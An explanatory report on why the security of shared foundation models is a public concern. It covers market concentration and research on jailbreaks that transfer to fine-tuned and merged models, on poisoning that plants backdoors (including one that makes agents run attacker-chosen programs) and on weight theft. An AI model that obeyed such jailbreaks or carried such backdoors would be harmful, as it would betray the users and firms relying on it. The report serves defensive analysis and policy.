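# Why the cybersecurity of foundation models is a public concern

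## What is a shared base model, and how many products depend on the same few?

A base model, or foundation model, is a large AI model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others reuse in their own products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The Brookings Institution working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models* finds a strong tendency towards market concentration, because training a leading model is very expensive while running it for one more customer is cheap. So a bank's chatbot and a tool that summarises court filings may run on the same base model, even if the firms that sell them are otherwise unrelated. A security flaw in that model can hurt both firms and their customers at once, and the customers had no say in how well it was protected. Whether this makes the security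 of base models a public concern depends first on how many products share a model.

A provider is an organisation that trains a base model and releases or hosts it. A downstream developer builds a product on someone else's base model, whether or not they change the model. (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term only for those who modify the model.) Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. There are many of them because providers rarely have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt a model to every industry.

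### One product, from the screen down to the chips

Microsoft sells a note-taking assistant for hospitals called Dragon Copilot. A doctor records the conversation with a patient and afterwards gets a draft of the clinical note to check. The doctor sees only the application's record button, templates and finished draft. Behind the application, according to Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on the product, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a large language model turns the text into notes and referral letters, and filters check the language model's input and output.

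The language model in such a product is often an adapted base model. Fine-tuning is further training that fits a base model to a particular task, in this case medical notes. The founders of Ambience Healthcare, a start-up with a competing assistant, told MIT News that they saw a big gap between general-purpose models and something robust enough for a clinic, and soon found that each area of medicine needed its own fine-tuning.

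The fine-tuned model is built on the base model, which consists of files of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The weights are stored on a cloud company's servers (for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's own Azure cloud), which depend on specialised chips. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, describes much the same layers for generative AI, but adds a separate one for training data between the cloud and the base model.

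Real products are messier than the diagram. Partnership on AI, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, points out that fine-tuning may or may not happen and that a single company often works at several layers, as Microsoft does here. It also matters how the product gets at its base model, because that largely settles who can repair a flaw. There are three usual routes:

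- The downstream developer uses a hosted model. The weights stay on the servers of the provider or its cloud partner, and the product sends requests over the internet. The provider can watch how customers use the model and can change it for all of them in one go.

- The downstream developer fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, is an example. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists it among the descendants of Meta's Llama 3 8B, next to Italian and Chinese versions of the same base. Meta can publish a better Llama, but it cannot reach into copies that other people already hold.

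- The firm uses a model indirectly, inside something it buys from another vendor. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released its own note-taking feature in February 2026. An Epic spokesperson said that it uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform", as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. The hospital deals with Epic, Epic deals with Microsoft, and the hospital may never learn which models drafted its notes. Epic has 42% of the hospital market.

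Some products mix these routes. Ambience Healthcare (2025) announced that it had trained a medical coding model with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This implies that Ambience customised a hosted model, shaping its behaviour but probably never holding its weights.

### What there is to secure

Computer security traditionally has three goals: keeping secrets, keeping data intact, and keeping systems running. All three apply to base models, and language models add another because they take instructions in ordinary language from almost anybody.

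- Secrecy of the weights. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model has the model, and can study it for flaws or strip out its safeguards in private. Open-weight models have no such secret to lose.

- Integrity of the training data and the weights. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. An attacker might also edit the weights directly. Either method can leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so that ordinary testing may well miss it.

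- Availability of the service. A hosted model is useful only while the provider's servers answer. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines has swapped this dependence for the job of keeping those machines up.

- Resistance to hostile inputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its provider trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them. The FSB, in an October 2025 report on how authorities monitor AI in finance, mentions the extraction of confidential information as the typical aim.

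Which of these matters most depends on how a clinic runs the model. A clinic that runs OpenBioLLM on its own computers has to worry about whether someone tampered with the file it downloaded, but has no reason to care whether Llama's weights are secret. A clinic that uses a hosted assistant also has to worry about outages.

All four properties concern attacks on the model, or attacks through it on the people who rely on it. Misuse is different because it involves using the model to attack third parties, as when a criminal gets it to write malicious software, and the victims need not be customers of any AI product. A provider could protect its model perfectly and still sell access to a fraudster. The two problems overlap, since a jailbreak can help a fraudster as well as someone trying to hijack a bank's chatbot, and stolen weights are useful for misuse. But they call for different remedies,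 and the public case for securing base models should show that weaknesses in the model itself do wide damage to those who depend on it, rather than rest on fears about malware or bioweapons.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. A tenant who props open the street door of an apartment block avoids carrying a key but makes every other flat easier to burgle. In a monoculture, many users depend on the same component and so share its flaws. If a town plants a street entirely with elms, one elm disease can kill every tree, whereas a mixed planting would lose only some. Base models may well have both features. The provider decides how much to spend on security, but others bear part of the loss if it spends too little, and they may all bear it in the same week. The Brookings paper warns of systemic vulnerabilities if one model, or a small set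 of models, spreads throughout the economy. Measurements of how close the economy is to that point are poor.

### Shares of business use

No public register lists which products run on which hosted models. Researchers usually rely instead on surveys of business customers, and the best-known surveys come from venture capital firms that have invested in the providers.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large enterprises for *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). It estimated each company's share of the enterprise market in mid-2025, measured by use in live products, at 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI, 20% for Google and 9% for Meta's Llama. Aigazine, which mentions a survey of 500 US executives, reports that Menlo's estimates at the end of the year were roughly 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and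 21% for Google. The combined share of the top three rose from 77% to 88% in about half a year, but part of that rise may be due to the different group of respondents.

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, got a very different ranking from a survey of senior executives at 100 of the world's largest companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, January 2026). OpenAI took about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Some 78% of the companies had an OpenAI model in production, and 44% had one from Anthropic. The survey firm did not pick respondents at random, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may lean towards companies further along with AI.

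So each investor found that the company it had backed was in the lead. This need not mean bad faith, because their samples differed. Menlo's mid-year sample included start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz looked only at very large firms and left out AI coding start-ups, which use models heavily and are a strong market for Anthropic. Positions also change fast. Menlo estimated that OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the figure for any single provider's share. The finding that the same three companies lead is much firmer, since two investors with rival stakes agree on it.

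*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and several co-authors work for insurers, brokers or the providers themselves. The figure comes from other publications rather than the paper's own measurements, so it may not be independent of the investors' surveys. The paper later lists the share of deployed AI agents that rely on these three providers among the things that nobody systematically tracks, so the 80% is best read as a fair guess.

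A provider's share is spread across several models, and a flaw in one may not exist in another. The Andreessen Horowitz survey gives a rough idea of how customers are distributed. Of Anthropic's customers, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time, in production. Of OpenAI's, 46% used GPT 5.2 or its Pro version, and many still ran older models that worked well enough. Even so, in both cases many large companies relied on the same one or two models.

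### Derived models on public hubs

Dependence on a base model is easier to measure when the model is open-weight. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model files, uploaders can tag a model with the base model it came from, and researchers can count the tags. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted monthly new derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open language models, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Lambert leads the ATOM Project, which argues for more American investment in open models, and a large lead for Chinese models such as Qwen helps that argument. But the list of tracked models is public and the filters are clear, so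 other people can check the count.

Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen depend heavily on who is counting. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. The same passage puts Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total, which makes Meta's about 58,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen in an emailed statement to Fortune (2026). TNW noted in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* that this is roughly double Hugging Face's count. Alibaba markets Qwen through its cloud business and benefits when Qwen looks like the default choice, while Hugging Face benefits when open models look important. Some of the gap could come from models on ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, which Hugging Face does not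 count.

None of these figures is a count of products. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and many derivatives are experiments that will never reach customers. But if a company fine-tunes Qwen and keeps the resulting model private, that model is not counted, however many people use the company's product.

Downloads on Hugging Face are very concentrated. The site has nearly two million models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49.6% of all downloads to 2,875 models that had made the weekly top 200 at some point between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face's March report, which draws on the paper's data elsewhere, attributes the same percentage to the 200 most popular models, but it has probably misreported the paper's finding.

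The study by Longpre and colleagues also contains the best evidence that supply has not simply become more concentrated. They credited each download to the original base model and ignored models more than a year old, which automated systems keep downloading needlessly. On that measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance after 2022, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about a fifth to more than half. The data covers image and speech models as well as text, and it ends in August 2025, when the researchers already saw signs of a new consolidation around DeepSeek and Qwen. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives of the language models on their list, so their 69% figure excludes the many less popular models outside it. They also found a different ranking on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. DeepSeek and Xiaomi together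 handled 58% of open-model traffic among the ten busiest models there in January 2026. Qwen's lead is therefore among people who adapt language models rather than across all open AI, but that is the relevant group for flaws that a derived model might inherit.

### Why the dependence is hard to see

Suppose a hospital group uses Dragon Copilot in one clinic, Epic's feature in another and Ambience in a third. It has contracts with three competing vendors, but their products may share a base model. Dragon Copilot relies on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Epic's models also run on Azure, and Microsoft supplies Epic with its Dragon speech technology, as Digital Health News reported in *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025). Ambience trained its coding model with OpenAI's tools. None of the three companies names the exact base model in these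 public descriptions, so the hospital cannot tell from them how many base models it depends on.

Indirect use of this sort is probably common. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that more than half of business spending on AI in 2025 went to finished applications, and the executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey reported a continuing shift towards third-party products for most uses. Each such purchase puts at least one more company between the user and the model.

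Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries for open-weight models: developers who fine-tune base models, or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and then publish the results under their own names. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the largest share of downloads was lmstudio-community (16.4%), which republishes other organisations' models in compressed form. Qwen's own account had 4.6%. Reading that ranking as a list of independent suppliers would badly misjudge who depends on whom. The site's tags do not fully solve this problem. Its records often lacked a model's ancestry, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace it for the most downloaded models.

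Financial regulators face the same problem, even though they have legal powers to ask. The FSB surveyed its member authorities and found that some banks and insurers report a model they bought and modified as "third-party", while others report the same kind of model as "internally developed". Many AI providers are entirely outside financial supervision. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded collect monitoring data every year, and none collects it more often. The FSB suggests tracking, among other indicators, the number of institutions using each widely used pre-trained model, which would measure monoculture in finance almost directly.

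### Second providers

Dependence matters less if a developer can switch quickly. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep "hot backups", which are second models from a different provider, connected and ready to take over. This is plausible for firms whose products consist mostly of prompts sent to a hosted model, and the insurers among the authors would have reason to look into it, but the paper gives no source.

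The nearest survey evidence comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which found that 81% of the large companies it surveyed were testing or running models from at least three families, up from 68% in its previous survey less than a year earlier. These companies are familiar with several suppliers, but a given product may not be able to switch quickly from one to another. Companies use several models mainly because different models are good at different jobs, so one company may run its customer-service system on OpenAI and its coding tools on Anthropic, with neither set up as a backup for the other. The 81% figure also counts models that a company is only testing. Wang and colleagues add that switching costs are rising. A developer that has fine-tuned one model would have to repeat much of the work on its backup, and keep repeating it as both models change.

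A backup model also helps mainly with outages. If the main model stops responding, the developer notices at once and can send requests elsewhere. But a model with a planted backdoor responds normally until the trigger appears in an input, so the developer has no reason to switch before then.

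## How does a weakness in a base model reach the products built on it?

A hospital that buys AI products from three vendors may depend on one base model. The security risk depends on how much of that model's weaknesses remains in the finished products. Developers write instructions for the model, add filters, fine-tune it, merge it with other models, or use its output to train new ones. Any of these steps could remove a flaw, but experiments since 2025 suggest that they often don't. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models far smaller than the leading hosted ones, because outside researchers can only inspect models whose weights they have.

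### The same weights behind many products

If a bank's chatbot and a tool that summarises court filings send requests to the same hosted model, they get their answers from the same weights. If some input makes the model ignore its instructions, that input is a threat to both products. Both use the model unmodified, so there is no need to show that the flaw survived a change.

Products built on the same model share its flaw, but the damage may differ because the products vary in what surrounds the model and what they allow it to do. Each developer writes standing instructions that go to the model with every request, and some add filters, as Microsoft does for Dragon Copilot. A jailbreak of a summarising tool may produce a bad summary, while the same jailbreak of an assistant that can send emails or change records could do much more harm.

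Instructions and simple filters probably do little to stop jailbreaks. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) tested both against its own jailbreaks, though only on fine-tuned open-weight models and not on a hosted one. On models derived from Llama 2 7B, the jailbreaks worked 69.6% of the time with no defence and 64.8% of the time when every request included a reminder to behave responsibly. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text made no difference. Large providers can afford stronger filters than these, but a small downstream developer probably cannot make up for a weak model with a carefully worded prompt.

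### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which might break a jailbreak found on the original. Tan and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets, producing five descendants per base model: two trained on general instructions, two on programming and one on school mathematics. They then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without access to the descendant they were going to attack. An attacker who downloaded Llama to attack a company's private version of it would be in much the same position.

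Their measure is the transfer success rate. For each harmful request, let B be 1 if the jailbreak gets a harmful answer out of the base model and 0 if it does not, and let D be the same for the descendant. A separate language model judges which answers are harmful. For N requests,

transfer success rate = (B₁D₁ + B₂D₂ + … + B_N D_N) / N

Each product is 1 only if the jailbreak works on both models, so a jailbreak that works only on the descendant counts as a failure, which is sensible for a measure of inheritance.

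With a standard published attack, the average rate ranged from 9.4% for descendants of Llama 2 13B to 39.6% for those of Baichuan2 7B. With a new attack that Tan and colleagues designed for this purpose, it ranged from 62.6% (Llama 2 13B) to 89.0% (DeepSeek 7B). To use the new attack, an attacker needs some other fine-tuned copies of the same base model to practise on, but these are easy to find on Hugging Face. Without a jailbreak, the descendants refused almost all harmful requests of the same kinds, so fine-tuning had not simply removed the safeguards.

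To test whether a shared base model mattered, the researchers also tried jailbreaks from each base model on the descendants of the others. With the standard attack, jailbreaks from a model's own base worked best, and those from unrelated bases were much less effective. With the stronger attack, the model's own base was still usually the best source, but many jailbreaks worked on unrelated families more than 60% of the time, and those from Qwen 7B worked better against DeepSeek's descendants than against Qwen's own. Jailbreaks from Llama 2 13B transferred worst, working on other families about 37% of the time on average. A product is therefore easier to attack if it shares a base model with the one the attacker practiced on, but a different base doesn't guarantee safety.

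The fine-tuning in these experiments was fairly light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. A company with millions of examples might move its model much further from the base. There are some signs that the result holds under other conditions. Tan and colleagues varied the length and intensity of training for one Llama 2 7B descendant and saw little change. When they added a round of training on human preferences, which providers use to make models more helpful and harmless, the rate fell only moderately, to between 54% and 76%. They also found similar weaknesses in models from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters. At 70 billion, however, they used only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The 52% to 64% they measured there may not hold for a developer who retrains the whole model.

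Jailbreaks that the researchers developed on one of five models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B also worked at moderate rates on the other four. An attacker who has one company's fine-tuned model could therefore use it to develop jailbreaks for another company's model built on the same base, even if the two companies have no dealings with each other.

Keeping the base model secret would probably not protect a developer much from these problems. Tan and colleagues cite methods that can identify the base model from a product's answers alone, often with more than 90% accuracy. Some firms have also advertised their models' origins, and Tan and colleagues give the coding companies Replit and Phind as examples.

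### Why fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, which the next layer works on. Earlier research that Tan and colleagues draw on found that fine-tuning leaves much of the structure of these representations intact, and that whether a model refuses a request depends on particular parts of them. If both findings are right, they would explain why a jailbreak that works on a base model would also work on a model fine-tuned from it. The parts responsible for refusals, which the jailbreak gets around, would be nearly the same in both models.

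The researchers tested this explanation by trying to predict which jailbreaks would transfer from the base model's representations alone. They trained a simple classifier on the results for four descendants and then tested it on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, it was right at least about 75% of the time when it used representations from the 15th layer or deeper. This held even when the fifth descendant was the mathematics model and the other four were unrelated to mathematics. So some of what determines whether a jailbreak will transfer is present in the base model before fine-tuning.

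An accuracy of 75% leaves much unexplained, and a classifier can detect a correlation that isn't causal. Stronger evidence comes from using the signal to guide an attack. On models derived from Llama 2 7B, the guided attack had a transfer success rate of 66% to 78%, compared with 2% to 9% for a similar attack without the signal.

Six existing defences did little to stop the new attack. They included extra training on examples of refusals and a method that directly changes the model's internal representations. Tan and colleagues then proposed a new defence. Before fine-tuning, the downstream developer secretly reorders and rescales the base model's weights without changing the model's answers. The developer then fine-tunes this copy, whose internals no longer match the public version's. The table gives average transfer success rates for the four base models used to test defences.

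| Base model | Standard attack | New attack | New attack, best of six existing defences | New attack, secret rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 47.4% | 23.4% |

This is a large improvement, and the fine-tuned models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. But the result is somewhat surprising, because the rearranged base model gives the same answers as the original. A jailbreak that works on one must therefore work on the other, so any protection has to come from how fine-tuning acts on the rearranged weights. Reordering alone should make no real difference to training, so the protection presumably comes from the rescaling. It would be unwise to rely on this defence until another group repeats the experiment,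 ideally with attacks designed to get round it. Each downstream developer would also have to apply it separately before fine-tuning and keep its own secret, and it does not protect products already in use.

### Merged models

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one through arithmetic on their weights, such as averaging. It takes little compute because it needs no further training, and Hugging Face hosts many merged models. Merging works best when the models were fine-tuned from the same base model, because their weights are then still similar enough to combine.

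Earlier work on the security of merging mostly studied flawed source models. If one of them has a backdoor or has lost its safeguards, the merged model may have the same problem. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead studied merges in which all the source models are well behaved. They fine-tuned six base models separately on each of the five datasets used in the earlier study. For each base, they merged two of the five fine-tuned versions as the target and prepared jailbreaks using only merges of the other three. They repeated this for all ten possible pairs.

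The merged models refused nearly every harmful request that came without a jailbreak. With one, they gave harmful answers between 61.3% (Llama 2 13B) and 89.1% (DeepSeek 7B) of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the figure stayed between 58% and 68% across six different methods of merging. Jailbreaks from one family were substantially weaker against merged models from another, so here the shared base seems to matter a great deal. (These rates count harmful answers from the merged model alone, whether or not the jailbreak also works on the base, so they are not strictly comparable with the rates for fine-tuned models above.)

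Zhe and colleagues also tried their jailbreaks on ordinary fine-tuned models, where the success rate was only 27% to 51%. They conclude that the weakness comes mainly from merging. This seems wrong, because they developed the jailbreaks on merged models, which probably made those models the easiest targets, and because Tan and colleagues got rates above 60% on fine-tuned models with no merging. A simpler explanation is that merged and fine-tuned models both keep much of the base model's weakness, and that an attack works best on the kind of model it was designed for. The two papers share authors, datasets and most base models, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to two.

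### When jailbreaks fail to transfer

The best evidence that products don't easily inherit a base model's weaknesses comes from models that take images as well as text. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that base versions of Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, would comply with harmful requests when shown one. Standard methods of doing this succeeded 80% to 99% of the time on the base models, which had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

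The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a small dataset designed to improve safety, and varied which parts they retrained. The success rate of the standard attacks fell to 0% when they retrained either the whole model or just the language part and the component that processes images. When they left the image component alone, between 24% and 71% of the attacks still worked. So an attack can depend on a single part of the base model, and a developer who retrains that part may remove the weakness without knowing it was there.

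But the same researchers developed a stronger attack that still worked on 96% of requests to the fully retrained 2-billion-parameter model and 87% of requests to the larger one. The weakness had survived full fine-tuning, although the standard attacks could no longer exploit it. A developer who tests a new product with old jailbreaks and sees them all fail could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weakness is gone.

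Even with the stronger attack, images that worked on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same series. This is a reason to define a model family by descent from particular weights rather than by brand name. When a provider trains a new model, old jailbreaks may stop working, but products that stay on the older version remain vulnerable.

The vision-language study also found that fine-tuning can introduce a weakness that the base model did not have. Without an attack, the 7-billion-parameter base model failed to refuse 0.38% of harmful requests. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its language part on a general-purpose dataset with no harmful intent, it failed to refuse 45.38%. This damage is not inevitable, since Tan and colleagues saw almost none in their text models. But because fine-tuning can cause it, a jailbreak that works on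 a finished product does not prove that the provider's base model was at fault.

All the inheritance results so far come from open-weight models, mostly with 13 billion parameters or fewer and several generations old. None of the three studies tests whether jailbreaks pass from a current hosted model to its fine-tuned versions. The attacks they describe require the base model's weights, which outsiders do not have for a hosted model unless somebody steals them. The poor transfer to GPT-4o is not evidence either way, because GPT-4o is not descended from Qwen. Inheritance is still likely in hosted models, because fine-tuning works in broadly the same way on them and the explanation from shared representations would therefore apply.

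### Backdoors planted before release

Unlike a jailbreak, which exploits a weakness that nobody intended, data poisoning lets an attacker create a weakness before the provider has finished the model. Base models learn from huge amounts of public web text, some of which anyone can edit.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much data a model trains on. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more of it. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed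 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They trained 72 models in all, counting repeats and variations.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total.

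A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could disrupt a service, but other backdoors could do far more harm. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. They planted it during fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old hosted model that they reached through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Poisoned fine-tuning data affects only the product that a developer trains on it and anything later derived from that product, while poison in the original training data could affect the whole model family.

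### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A poisoned base model goes through a lot more training before anyone uses it. In post-training, the provider teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and downstream developers may then fine-tune it. The case for public concern depends a good deal on whether a backdoor survives this training.

Souly and colleagues have only partial evidence on whether backdoors survive further training. They planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on it as inconclusive. In 2024, one group found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish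 survived two kinds of post-training, but it tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, some of which had trained on less data than is normal for their size. Another group found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but it inserted them after the main training.

A more complete test followed in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data, then post-trained them on clean data. The finished models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made them download and run a program chosen by the attacker, which is much more serious than producing gibberish.

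In the largest model, the backdoor survived every stage of post-training, but its success rate afterwards depended on the trigger. The rate was 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text of a kind already on the victim's computer, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would first have to place where the agent would read it. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower. The researchers justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

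Ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in fewer than 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests of ability. Checking the base model before post-training would not have helped much either, because the backdoor rarely worked until clean training had taught the model the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor therefore became usable through further training, which is sometimes proposed as a cure for backdoors.

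Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% by poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than 200 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. They also tried smaller amounts, down to 0.0005% of the text. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's amount, and the largest model's backdoor still worked some of the time. An attacker might also be able to poison as much as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a training set takes from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used set.

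The success rate rose with model size in every version of the experiment. With the ordinary-text trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues warn that the trend may continue in the leading models. That is possible, but the experiment covered only three sizes, and even the largest was small. The leading models also go through far more post-training than these did. Only their providers could run the same experiment at full scale.

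Fine-tuning by a downstream developer also differs from a provider's post-training, because it may use unrelated data and take place in several rounds. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests this case with models that already contain a backdoor at release. The models go through one round of clean fine-tuning on the task that the attacker had poisoned, and another on programming and mathematics. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews this and related work, and notes that some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, which researchers have explored as a lightweight remedy. Its own results suggest that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor. A downstream developer does not know how that was done, and so cannot assume that fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

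### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train one model on the output of another because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. They can read the output first and remove anything objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that this check would miss, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. Afterwards, the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B. Another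 group has since shown it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Unlike the work on inherited jailbreaks, this research includes hosted models, though they are no longer current.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. The likely reason is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights, and training on them nudges a student toward the teacher only if both started from the same weights.

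This considerably limits how often a fault can spread this way, because the most common reason to train on another model's output is to teach a smaller, cheaper model, which normally starts from different weights. A company is exposed if it customises a base model, uses it to generate training data, and then trains another copy of the same base on that data. If the first copy has picked up a hidden fault, the second may acquire it even if the company has read every line of the data and found nothing wrong.

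How much of a security problem this poses is an open question, because a preference for cats is harmless and much simpler than a backdoor with a trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the student also becomes more likely to have traits related to the teacher's. Early in training, the student shifts towards a group of similar traits, and the shift later becomes more specific. A developer who tests the student only for faults already known in the teacher could therefore miss a related fault.

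Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by retraining all the model's weights, at greater cost. The explanation would be hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of how its fine-tuning service works.

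## What happens when the provider itself is attacked or goes offline?

A product built on a model depends on the organisation that stores and runs the model, as well as on the model's own resistance to jailbreaks and backdoors. An attacker who breaks into a provider could copy the weights, alter the model, or alter the software that connects it to customers. A fault or a government order may also force a provider to stop serving a model. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they may never learn of a theft or an alteration.

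### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights leaves the original in place, so a bank's chatbot that runs on the model keeps working and the bank has no reason to suspect a problem. The danger to the bank comes from what the thief can learn from the copy.

An attacker who has stolen a model's weights can test jailbreaks without going through the provider's servers, where the provider could record requests, limit them or close the account. The attacker can make millions of attempts unobserved, inspect the model's internal representations each time instead of seeing only its answers, and retrain the model to stop refusing. Jailbreaks often work on other models in the same family, so the thief could perfect one in private and then use it on the bank's chatbot.

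Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

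RAND's study supplied the scale that people still use to discuss weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with guns. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker that each should usually stop:

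- SL1 stops amateurs and crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular.

- SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. The provider keeps the weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, and has outsiders review its defences.

- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy.

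- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hackers. The provider isolates the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

- SL5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Leading providers seem to be around the middle of this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3 and says Anthropic has adopted some SL4-type measures, such as letting only approved programs run. Thiergart placed them slightly lower in a talk called *Security*, saying that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun on SL4. Thiergart also pointed out that no lab states its level publicly, so both estimates are informed guesses.

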